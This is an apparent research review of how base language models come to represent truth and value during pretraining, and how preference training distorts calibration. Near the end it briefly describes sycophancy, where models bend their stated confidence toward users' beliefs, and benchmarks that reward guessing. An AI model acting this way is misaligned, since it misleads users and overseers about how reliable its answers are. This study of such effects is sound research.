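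To separate the explanations, researchers need a base model whose training data they can search, such as Olmo 3, and events with good independent records. They could then compare how often something happens, how often the training text describes it and how often the model describes it in ordinary continuations. In the earlier example of Saturday trips, storms hit 20% of the families but made up 42% of the posts. If a model trained on those posts wrote about storms 42% of the time, it would be accurately reproducing the slant in its training text. If it wrote about them only 30% of the time, and undercounted other bad outcomes in the same way, it would be favouring good outcomes more than its training text does. Researchers could also vary the apparent author. If the lean disappeared when the text looked like a weather station's log, it would come from the kind of writer the model was imitating.

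## How a representation of truth forms during pretraining

A base model can write too many storms into its holiday stories and still represent in its activations which statements are true. Researchers have repeatedly found that linear probes can separate true sentences from false ones in large language models. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed account of why pretraining would produce such a signal and how a network could compute it. The account requires only that a model memorises facts and that false statements tend to appear together, so it involves no ratings or notion of value.

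### The company that true statements keep

Ravfogel and colleagues start from what they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can raise the probability of the second and so lower its loss. The idea is close to the persona hypothesis, but it doesn't require truthful writers to share a style.

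They tested the hypothesis on MAVEN-FACT, a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators judged whether each event mentioned had happened. Of about 71,000 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were labeled "certain-false". Two mentions from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, compared with the 0.044% expected if false mentions were scattered at random. So if one mention is false, the chance that another in the same article is also false rises from about 2.1% to 4.3%.

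These labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, not whether its statements are true, which weakens the check. "The bank did not raise interest rates" may be true, but the raising of rates in it is labelled certain-false. Some of the clusters may therefore be articles about cancelled plans or denied accusations. The hypothesis is still plausible, because conspiracy websites, for example, contain many false statements. But these figures don't measure how strongly false statements cluster in the text that models learn from.

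### What a hidden truth bit is worth

To study the mechanism without the complications of real text, Ravfogel and colleagues created an artificial dataset in which every subject has exactly one correct attribute. Each training example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random picks from the full list of attributes. A single bit, hidden from the model, therefore determines whether the whole example is true.

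Suppose that 99% of the examples are true and there are 512 attributes, as in their main experiment. Consider a model that has memorised the facts but ignores the hidden bit. When it predicts the last token, it gives the correct attribute a probability of about 0.99 and spreads the other 0.01 over the whole list. This costs it 0.01 on a true example and 10.84 on a false one. A model that has worked out the bit from the first two tokens pays nothing on a true example and ln 512, or 6.24, on a false one. It saves 0.01 on 99% of the examples and about 4.6 on the rest, for an average of 0.056. As the number of attributes grows, the saving approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

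$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

It is largest, at 0.69, when half the examples are true, and it falls to zero when all of them are. Keeping track of truth therefore doesn't help a model predict a corpus without errors.

The two attributes in the toy data are also always true or false together, a much stronger link than any in the news articles. Learning that one event in an article didn't happen improves a prediction about a second event by only about 0.0002 on the same scale, compared with 0.10 if the two always went together. A long document contains many such clues, so they may still be useful in combination.

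### How the circuit works

The simplest model that Ravfogel and colleagues studied has one layer. At each token, it averages signals from all the tokens so far and adds the result to the current token's activations. It then normalises the activations, which means dividing the whole list of numbers by its length (the square root of the sum of the squares). After training, the tokens contribute these signals:

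| Token | Adds | Subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| France (subject) | Prediction of "Paris" | Marker for "France" |
| Paris (attribute) | Marker for "France" | Prediction of "Paris" |
| Rome (attribute) | Marker for "Italy" | Prediction of "Rome" |

The subject brings up the attribute that the model remembers, and the attribute brings up the subject it belongs to. In "France Paris", everything cancels if the signals are equally strong. In "France Rome", nothing cancels and all four signals remain. If α₁ and α₂ are the strengths of the two marker signals and β₁ and β₂ those of the two prediction signals, the squared length of what remains is larger for a false pair by

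$$2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$$

Suppose every strength is 1. Averaging over two tokens halves each signal, so the remainder has a squared length of 0 for the true pair and 1 for the false one. The rest of the activations, which record the current token and its position, have a squared length of 2 in both cases. The total length is √2 (about 1.41) for the true pair and √3 (about 1.73) for the false one. Normalisation divides by these lengths, so the position signal falls from 1 to about 0.71 after a true pair and 0.58 after a false one. A linear probe can easily detect this difference.

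No linear probe could separate the true pairs from the false ones before normalisation. The activations for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" add up to the same total as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris", so no weighted sum of the activations can be above a threshold for both true pairs and below it for both false pairs.

The same division changes what the model predicts next. When the model reaches "Japan", it produces a signal for "Tokyo". After a true pair, the activations have a smaller norm, so normalisation leaves this signal stronger and the model gives "Tokyo" a higher probability. After a false pair such as "France Rome", the signal for "Tokyo" is weaker, and the leftover signal for "Paris" is equally strong. The model therefore spreads its probability more widely, as it should when the last attribute is random.

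The model learns recall first because it immediately helps to predict the first attribute, and the cancelling signals develop later. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that three large training steps are enough to produce the whole structure in a simplified version of the model. In the version with fixed averaging, the structure appears even when every training example is true, so the model can separate true examples from false ones without having seen a false one. But when the model also learned which tokens to attend to, training only on true examples led it to ignore the first pair, and no truth signal formed.

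### Memorisation first, truth later

The main experiment trained every part of the network, including the attention and the initial representation of each token. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of 128 examples, and then chose the correct attribute on more than 99% of true examples. It was just as confident on false examples, where the correct attribute almost never followed.

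A linear probe could not yet tell true examples from false ones, but it abruptly became able to after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model began to use this information by lowering the probability of the memorised attribute after a false pair. The mechanism resembled the simpler one. Subjects and their correct attributes had taken on roughly opposite representations along the main direction of variation, so they cancelled when averaged, and probes again succeeded only after normalisation.

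The delay makes sense, since a model can't compare an attribute with a memorised one until it has memorised some. Memorising the facts also helps more, lowering the loss on an attribute from about 6.2 to nearly zero in most examples, whereas working out the hidden bit lowers it by an average of 0.056. Making errors rarer lengthened the delay, but the truth signal still appeared when 99.9% of examples were true.

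In these experiments, "truth" means only the attribute that most often follows a subject in the training data. If most writers said the capital of Australia was Sydney, the circuit would recall "Sydney" and treat "Canberra" as a mismatch. False attributes in the toy data are also always improbable, so a probe that detected improbable attributes would do exactly as well as one that detected false ones.

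The toy circuit shows how a truth signal could form without preference data, contrary to what the blend view predicts. A defender of the blend view could reply that people's values may still affect what the model memorises. If people repeat a flattering story about a national hero more often than the accurate one, the circuit will mark the accurate version as false. The model would then have a separate variable for truth, but people's wishes would have influenced which claims it marks as true.

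### From toy data to language

Ravfogel and colleagues next used CounterFact, a dataset of simple claims such as where someone was born or which language they speak. They made false versions by swapping in another answer of the same type, joined sentences into pairs that were both true or both false, and trained small transformers on one type of fact at a time. The models again memorised the facts first and separated true from false later. By the end of training, the separation in the final layer was almost perfect. These models had the usual components that the toy model lacks, so the result doesn't depend on the simplified architecture. But the researchers paired true sentences with true ones and false with false themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that they occur together often enough in ordinary text for this to happen.

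The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, using claims about the languages people speak. Linear probes separated true claims from false ones with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. The researchers then placed two other claims before the one the model had to complete. When those two claims were false instead of true, the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of 4.55.

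The hypothesis predicts this fall, but surprising text of any kind might also lower a model's confidence. Putting true but surprising claims before the test sentence would help separate the two explanations. Steering provides more specific evidence. At layer 11, Ravfogel and colleagues added three times the average difference in activations between true and false sentences. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false claims, so the direction that separates true from false sentences affects what the model writes.

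### Truth across training checkpoints

Ravfogel and colleagues examined the released checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B, a base model from the research group EleutherAI. Checkpoints are copies of the network saved during training. Each checkpoint was given a series of four factual statements in which the first three were either all true or all false. The entropy gap in the table is how much more uncertain the model was about the final word after false statements than after true ones. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true context above a random false one, so 0.5 means guessing.

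| Training step | Correct word ranked first | Entropy gap | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.421 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 83.5% | 0.479 | 0.82 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance to the two phases, because the entropy gap keeps widening after memorisation has slowed. The resemblance is loose, since most of the probe's improvement came in the first 20,000 steps, while the model was still rapidly learning facts, and there was no sudden jump. They suggest the difference arises because a real model is exposed to new facts throughout training. The probe scores are also noisy, since the untrained network scored 0.38 when it should have scored about 0.5.

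They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up over many layers. So the toy circuit shows that next-token training can produce a truth signal, but Pythia probably computes its signal differently.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, provide stronger checkpoint evidence from a much larger set of facts. They made pairs of statements from Wikidata, an online database, and changed only the answer. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version says "United States Marine Corps". The wrong answer is always true of someone else, so a probe can't succeed just by learning which answers are usually right. With a million labelled examples, probes on OLMo 3 gave these results:

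| Stage | AUC, 7B model | AUC, 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| After 10,000 steps (7B) or 15,000 (32B) | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| End of the main pretraining stage | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Released base model | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The middle row best shows what raw text teaches, because it comes before midtraining, which adds instructions and worked reasoning. By then, both models already had a fairly readable signal of whether quite obscure statements were true. The signal is also clearer in larger models. In the Qwen2.5 family of base models, the AUC of a probe that reads every layer rose from 0.82 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.94 at 72 billion.

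However, with only 1,000 labels instead of a million, the AUC was about 0.79 for the released 7B model and 0.85 for the 32B model. A probe trained on a million labels may be combining many small clues, such as which sorts of names go with which armies, instead of reading one variable that the model uses. Probes on the first layer did little better than chance, so at least the clues are not already present in the last word of the sentence.

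These tests include unfamiliar truths but no popular misconceptions. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested misconceptions using the answers of OLMo 3 checkpoints, without probes. The prompt first gave correctly labeled examples of obviously true or false claims, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to judge common misconceptions or surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year.

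As training went on, the models switched back and forth between judging what was true and judging what merely sounded true, even though their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. The paper's sharpest swings were on a similar arithmetic test, in which OLMo 3 32B had to solve a problem after seeing examples whose answers happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

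Wen and colleagues think that simple and more general circuits compete for a model's limited capacity, and that recent training data affect which prevails. For truth, though, the examples in the prompt fit both "say whether it is true" and "say whether it sounds true", so a model that switches between checkpoints may instead represent both properties throughout and change only in which task it infers. Wu and Wei tested only five or six checkpoints from the main stage of each model's training, on ordinary facts, so the steady improvement they found doesn't show whether such rapid swings occur.

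### What else a truth probe might detect

Some critics doubt that a system trained to predict text could represent truth at all. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that the goal of a process doesn't determine the means by which it succeeds. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and we still track the truth about many things because it is useful. But they think researchers need better evidence before saying that a model has something like beliefs, and they propose four standards:

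- Accuracy: the representation should be mostly right on matters where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: it should respect logic, so that a statement and its negation get opposite values and rewording makes no difference.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work for cities, numbers and people alike.
- Use: the model should rely on it when producing text.

Accuracy is the easiest criterion to test, but the results are also the easiest to misread. The test requires settled, unambiguous claims, and for such claims truth coincides with several other properties. Herrmann and Levinstein mention "true and believed by most Westerners" and "true and easily verifiable online". A probe that has learned one of these properties instead of truth will score just as well, and testing it on more claims of the same kind will not reveal the difference.

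In earlier work, they retested Azaria and Mitchell's probes on sentences with negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had received some training on other negated sentences, which shows that the probes had not learned to detect truth in general.

Another method, by Burns and colleagues, uses no truth labels and searches for a direction that satisfies coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein found this method fragile as well. "Most Westerners believe it" is roughly as coherent as "it is true", because people who believe a claim usually reject its negation. Herrmann and Levinstein note that Farquhar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023.

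The model may also have no relevant structure, with the probe creating it from the labels. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested this by giving Llama 3.1 8B random weights and training four kinds of probe on statements about animals. Their AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four on the model with its trained weights. So pretraining does create structure that the probes detect. But random weights also contain no information about which sentences are common, so this comparison doesn't show whether the probes detect truth or familiarity.

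The steering result for Llama 3 8B partly meets the standard of use. It doesn't settle what the direction represents, because giving more weight to "what people usually say" would also make the model more likely to give the correct language, since the usual answer is the true one for simple facts.

### How far truth directions generalise

A probe that had learned a superficial feature of one dataset should fail on very different material. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind mostly worked well on the others. They failed on sycophantic lying and on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them.

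That last result alone would be weak evidence for a general truth direction, since a probe with enough examples can combine several unrelated clues. But the researchers also removed directions from the activations one at a time, and found some shared by all the kinds of truth, some shared by only a few, and some specific to one. Steering along the specific directions changed the models' behaviour more than steering along the general ones. A general truth signal seems to exist, but the models apparently rely more on the specialised ones, so the standard of uniformity is only partly met.

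Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, also found that truth directions appeared in earlier layers for factual questions and in later layers for reasoning, and that they worked less consistently as tasks changed in difficulty. Even a simple instruction to judge whether a statement was correct changed the directions and how well they carried over to other material. A researcher who probes one layer with one prompt could easily conclude that a direction is universal, or that it doesn't exist.

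Popular misconceptions remain the hardest case. The toy circuit can't identify the truth when most documents state a falsehood, but the co-occurrence hypothesis suggests how a model might. Suppose 300 documents say the capital of Australia is Canberra and 700 say it is Sydney. The writers of the first group get 95% of their other facts right, and the writers of the second get 60% right. A model that learned this difference could treat "Canberra" as a sign of a reliable document, even though it is the less common answer and nobody has labelled it as correct. If the careful writers made the same mistake as everyone else, though, the surrounding text would not provide this clue.

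## How representations of value form, and whether they are separate from truth

A model has to memorise facts before it can track which statements are true. Tracking whether a writer approves of something is much easier, because the writer's words often show it. Tracking approval also helps a model predict the rest of a review. Representations of value should therefore form easily during pretraining, and the evidence suggests that they do. It is harder to establish whether they are separate from representations of truth.

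### From sentiment to wellbeing

In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. Training used no labels for which reviews were positive, yet one of the network's 4,096 units closely tracked the reviewer's opinion. When the researchers fixed this unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. In 2023 Curt Tigges and colleagues found that positive and negative text differed along a single direction in the activations of newer base models, including GPT-2 and Pythia. Removing that direction made the models much worse at classifying film reviews.

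Not every method finds such a direction. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) used short stories about nine emotions to search 14 language models for an axis from unpleasant to pleasant. It did not detect the axis in three older small models, including one Pythia model.

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) used pairs of everyday events from the utilitarian part of ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements. Human raters had marked the more pleasant event in each pair. In one pair, someone buys a toothbrush, and the bristles either feel soft or hurt the person's gums. These descriptions rely less than film reviews do on words such as "superb" and "dull".

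The researchers put each pair into a prompt in both orders and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then used principal component analysis to find the single direction along which these differences varied most, and used human labels only to decide which end of it meant "more pleasant". With this direction alone, the researchers could identify the more pleasant event 73.7% of the time using OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT-large, an older language model, scored 74.6% after fine-tuning on the whole ETHICS training set.

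The 73.7% was the best result from many combinations of model and prompt, but the test set had about 5,000 pairs, so picking the best can have inflated it only slightly. A bigger problem is that the events in each pair differ mainly in how pleasant they are, so the direction of greatest variation was likely to be pleasantness. Most of the prompts also mentioned pleasantness. Text-embedding-ada-002 is also not a base model in the usual sense, because developers train embedding models to give similar texts similar numbers. The study shows that a model can represent wellbeing without training on moral labels, but it doesn't show that next-token prediction alone is enough to produce that representation.

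### Moral judgements without labels

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, provide more direct evidence about base models. They used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B, and a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. The method gives a model a set of unlabelled claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and searches for the set of true and false labels that fit together best. Leaving out a weighting factor, the score of a set of labels is

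$$\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labelled claims}) \;-\; \text{penalty for contradictions}$$

where $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ its label. The search starts with a few random labels. It then repeatedly proposes a label for another claim, or a new label for an old one, and repairs any contradictions, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both being true. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it so as not to get stuck.

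The resulting coherent labels agreed with human judgements at least 81% of the time for all four models, on 2,024 everyday judgements from a collection called Norm Bank. When asked directly, without examples, Llama 3.1 8B did barely better than chance and the 70B model scored about 75%. The chat versions beat the base models when asked directly, but were still less accurate than the coherent labels.

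Results on ETHICS were less even. On commonsense morality, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% in Mistral 7B. On the utilitarian comparisons, it reached only 60% in both of these small base models, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 82%. The two small models did worse on the utilitarian comparisons with this method than the embedding model did with one direction, although the samples and prompts were different.

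Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have considerable latent moral reasoning ability. Some of the improvement probably comes instead from showing a model many labelled claims at once, which makes the task clearer, since the base models in the comparison saw none. But the model itself produced those labels, so the agreement with human judgements must have come from pretraining. Some of that agreement may be memorization, since ETHICS was public years before these models were released.

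The experiment doesn't separate value from truth, because the model has to judge value by calling a claim such as "What I did was clearly wrong" true or false. Another part of the study comes closer. It combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people and worded each combination in two ways, such as "poor people have the right to own property" and "poor people should have the right to own property". A model made an error if it failed to affirm the right. The base models made errors in 12.0% of cases on average and the chat models in 9.9%, while coherent labelling reduced the error rate to 4.1%. All the models made fewer errors with the "should" wording.

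The paper treats the errors as social bias, but some of the statements without "should" are doubtful as descriptions of the world. For example, the benchmark marks a model wrong for answering that people from North Korea can't leave their country freely, although in practice they can't. The gap between the two wordings could therefore partly reflect an ability to distinguish how things are from how they ought to be, which the separate-variables view predicts, and the benchmark provides no way to separate this ability from prejudice.

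### When value appears in training

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained linear probes on 37 early checkpoints of the base model OLMo 2 1B, spaced 1,000 steps apart. The probes had to distinguish between paired sentences that differed in only a word or two. The table gives the first checkpoint at which the probes' average accuracy reached 70%, and the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses only which words a sentence contains.

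| What the probe separates | Example | Step | Words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral and neutral acts | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 1,000 | 86% |
| Positive and negative opinions | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 2,000 | 80% |
| Better and worse acts, judged in context | lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" | 5,000 | 63% |
| Correct and faulty grammar | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 6,000 | 59% |

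The order of appearance exactly matches the order in the last column. As Reblitz-Richardson points out, these dates therefore mostly reflect how easily the answer can be guessed from individual words.

In a stricter test, the probe was trained on three kinds of moral contrast and tested on a fourth, which shared almost none of their key words. On the finished model it was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the classifier that used only words. Most of this ability appeared between steps 2,000 and 9,000. By step 9,000, the model had trained on about 19 billion tokens, less than 1% of its full training text.

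Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model infers moral value from context. A simpler possibility is that it represents how pleasant each word is. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are all more pleasant than "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty", so a probe for pleasantness would also succeed on new words. But pleasantness can't explain every case, because giving bread to a "hungry" stranger counts as better than giving it to a "wealthy" one, even though "hungry" is the less pleasant word. Either way, the model learned something general about value from raw text very early in training.

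These results don't establish that value comes before truth. The truth probes on Pythia and OLMo 3 kept improving over a much longer stretch of training, but those tests also used larger models and required knowledge of particular facts. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, come closest to a fair comparison. They applied the same kind of probe to 360 checkpoints of one base model, Amber 7B, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA and toxic and harmless statements about minorities. For both, accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated. But they didn't compare when the two signals appeared, and the two tests may not be equally hard. There still seems to be no study that follows truth and value through one training run with closely matched tests.

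### Several kinds of value

Goodness may not be a single variable inside a model. Moral Foundations Theory, an influential account in psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and sometimes adds liberty. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the first five in seven base models and their post-trained versions. They built a direction for each concern from short moral scenarios and tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled. All five directions separated the posts in every base model, though some only weakly. The directions therefore existed before post-training, which strengthened some and weakened others.

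*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that six moral directions in base OLMo models overlap. The average cosine between them was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. Directions for unrelated, non-moral concepts were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.013. The moral directions therefore seem to share a component, and this arrangement formed early in pretraining. However, each direction came from only 32 pairs of sentences, and the shared component might be emotional intensity rather than morality.

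Overlap between representations of different kinds of value can distort a model's judgements. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) used sentences whose moral value varied independently of their grammar or of the price of an object in the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. Human ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.46 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 for grammar, and one about paying for clean water 9.29. Its ratings of economic value had a correlation of 0.73 with morality but only about 0.3 with actual prices. Grammar and price hardly affected its moral ratings, though.

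This looks like evidence for a blend, because a model can be right or wrong about grammar and price. But the price test is ambiguous, since the prompt asked for the economic value of each sentence, not of the watch, and donating a kidney or funding clean water arguably has economic value too. The grammar result is harder to explain without a blend, although some larger models showed little or no such effect.

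Most of these ratings came from post-trained models. Cho and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of three models and found overlapping directions in both, so post-training can't be the only cause of the overlap. They suspect that the word "good" contributes, since people use it for deeds, sentences and purchases.

They also reversed the moral component of the activations while the models made their ratings. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55 and also improved grammar ratings. It left ratings of animal size unchanged, so the moral direction interferes with only some of the model's judgements.

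### Tests of overlap between truth and value

None of this work directly tests whether a model confuses what is true with what is good. The best evidence comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, because its "ethical truths" are value judgements. The dataset labels "I told the jury the correct information" as true because it describes good behaviour, not because anyone verified it. So when a probe trained on facts also works on these sentences, it is separating good acts from bad ones.

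Such probes transferred well in Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model, which implies that truth and value overlap substantially. But the signal that all the kinds of truth share may be whether most people would accept a sentence, rather than truth or goodness. Most people accept both correct facts and decent behaviour, so this could also explain the transfer.

Nobody seems to have published the angle between a truth direction and a value direction in a base model. The angle would be a natural measure of overlap, but a limited one, because two probes can be nearly at right angles and still agree on most sentences if they differ mainly in dimensions along which the activations vary little. In the same study, the ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well they transferred, while a version that gave more weight to directions along which the activations vary a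 lot explained 98%.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) took a different approach, which resembles the distinction between probability and value in the theory behind shouldness. The researchers extracted one direction for how likely an event is and another for how good it is. They combined the two readings into an expected loss:

$$\text{Risk} = \mathbb{E}[\max(0, -U)]$$

Here $U$ is the utility of a possible consequence, and the average gives more weight to more likely consequences. These averages correlated positively with a third direction, which the researchers had extracted for risk itself. So a model can contain usable signals for both probability and value. But the paper mainly used chat models, so the separation between the two might have come from post-training, as the blend view would predict.

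If truth and value are separate, steering a model towards truth shouldn't change its values. Qian and colleagues took a truth direction from a checkpoint halfway through Amber's pretraining and added it to AmberChat, the post-trained version. Truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 39% to 73% and toxic output fell from 9.2% to 3.6%, which suggests a link between truth and value. But when they fine-tuned AmberChat on truthful answers, adjusting only a small number of weights, toxic output fell even further, to 0.8%, while truthful answers fell to 32%. This weakens the evidence for a link, because toxicity can evidently fall for reasons unrelated to truth, such as a change of style.

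Steering a model towards factual accuracy can even make it less safe. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that doing so made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The reverse test is to steer value and then check factual knowledge. When Yu and colleagues steered models along the moral directions, answers to a questionnaire about moral concerns changed as expected in both base and post-trained models. At moderate steering strengths, the models did about as well as before on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. This fits the separate-variables view, but most MMLU questions have little moral content, so a moral direction would have little opportunity to distort the answers.

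A better test would use statements in which truth and value vary independently:

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| True | Vaccination wiped out smallpox. | Smallpox killed millions of people. |
| False | Smallpox never killed anyone. | Smallpox still kills millions every year. |

If a base model represents truth separately from value, a truth probe should rank both true statements in the top row above both false statements in the bottom row. If the two are blended, the probe should score "Smallpox never killed anyone" too high and "Smallpox killed millions of people" too low. Researchers could also run this test on checkpoints of a single model to learn when in training any separation appears.

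### Truthfulness data and political leaning

Training a model on facts can also change how it scores opinions. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score correct statements above incorrect ones. They started from three sizes of base Pythia, which had no earlier preference training, and used four datasets about science, well-known people and things, common misconceptions and everyday facts. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average. The gap usually grew with model size.

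The researchers had searched the training data for political content, found very little and removed it. They also trained a simple model on short sequences of words, to check whether false statements and right-leaning ones merely shared wording. Shared wording could explain the result for the everyday facts, which a language model had written, but not for the other three datasets.

The lean to the left was strongest on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and the reward models gave higher scores to right-leaning statements on taxation and the death penalty. This pattern is hard to explain only by the facts favouring one side on subjects such as climate change. Another possible explanation, based on the persona hypothesis, is that the sources Pythia learned to treat as reliable also tend to lean left, so training on truth could favour their opinions too. Fulay and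 colleagues didn't test this, and they leave the cause open. The statements themselves may also have contributed, because GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, wrote them and may have made one side sound more factual.

Whatever the cause, the result shows that truth and value can be linked even if a model has a separate direction for each. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and it can strengthen anything the model learned to associate with true statements during pretraining.

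### Why representing value is different from preferring it

A base model can represent cruelty without favouring or opposing it. It can use the same knowledge of which acts are cruel to write a villain who commits them and a judge who condemns them.

Steering doesn't settle the question either. When steering along the direction for care makes a model agree more strongly with statements about compassion, this shows that the model uses the direction to work out what to write. Changing the prompt to describe a more compassionate person could have the same effect. Evidence of a preference would have to be a tendency that persists when nothing in the context calls for it.

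High accuracy on Norm Bank or ETHICS means that a model can predict what particular groups of people approve of. Norm Bank records its participants' judgements, whether or not they are correct, and the raters for ETHICS were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. A model could predict the judgements of a group with completely different values equally well.

A signal that guides the model's own choices would be closer to a preference. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a possible example in Qwen3-8B, a direction that tracks the model's estimate of how well its current task will go and influences whether it changes its approach. The paper doesn't test whether this direction comes from pretraining or post-training.

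## What preference training changes in outputs and inside the model

Preference training makes a model favour some answers over others. One of the first effects researchers noticed was that the model's probabilities became a worse guide to whether its answers were right.

### Calibration before and after

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when they improve accuracy. The OpenAI report made this problem widely known.

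Nakkiran and colleagues found the same for answers in ordinary sentences. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer. Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step, because a model can match its confidence to its accuracy only if it can predict its own answer before it starts writing. So preference training seems to be one cause of poor calibration, though it isn't the only one. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base version and the one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the one trained with DPO.

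Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, can be large after post-training. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured an error of 25.2% on medical exam questions for a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It then used a pretrained model's confidence to correct the post-trained model's, without needing the right answers, and the error fell to 5.4%. The same method, with Gemma 3 12B as the pretrained model, cut GPT-4o's error from 21.2% to 7.0%.

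Rewarding good answers can cause overconfidence, even if raters judge perfectly. Suppose that, on a class of questions with two possible answers, a base model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.7 and that answer is right 70% of the time. Raters give right answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The model can't separate the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, so its favoured answer gets an average reward of 0.7 and the other answer gets 0.3. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.2, the optimal model multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{(0.7-0.3)/0.2}$, or about 7.4. This raises the favoured answer's probability to 0.95, although that answer is still right only 70% of the time.

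In Wagner and Abend's terms, the model has moved towards the response distribution, which favours the single best guess. That is a sensible way to answer questions, but the model's probabilities no longer match how often each answer is right.

*Know When You're Wrong* provides evidence that the training objective can do this damage regardless of what people prefer. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which was already post-trained, on the same data using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while the other two methods made calibration worse. For DPO, the accepted answers were the labels from the supervised data, and the rejected ones were wrong labels picked at random or, for trivia and arithmetic, empty replies. The pairs therefore contained no human judgements of style or tone.

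Raters' preferences can add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* mentions sycophancy, which leads models to adjust their confidence to the user's beliefs, and benchmarks that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. The chat format may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in that format. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, these models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it comes from the user. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was also more sensitive to question wording than the base version.

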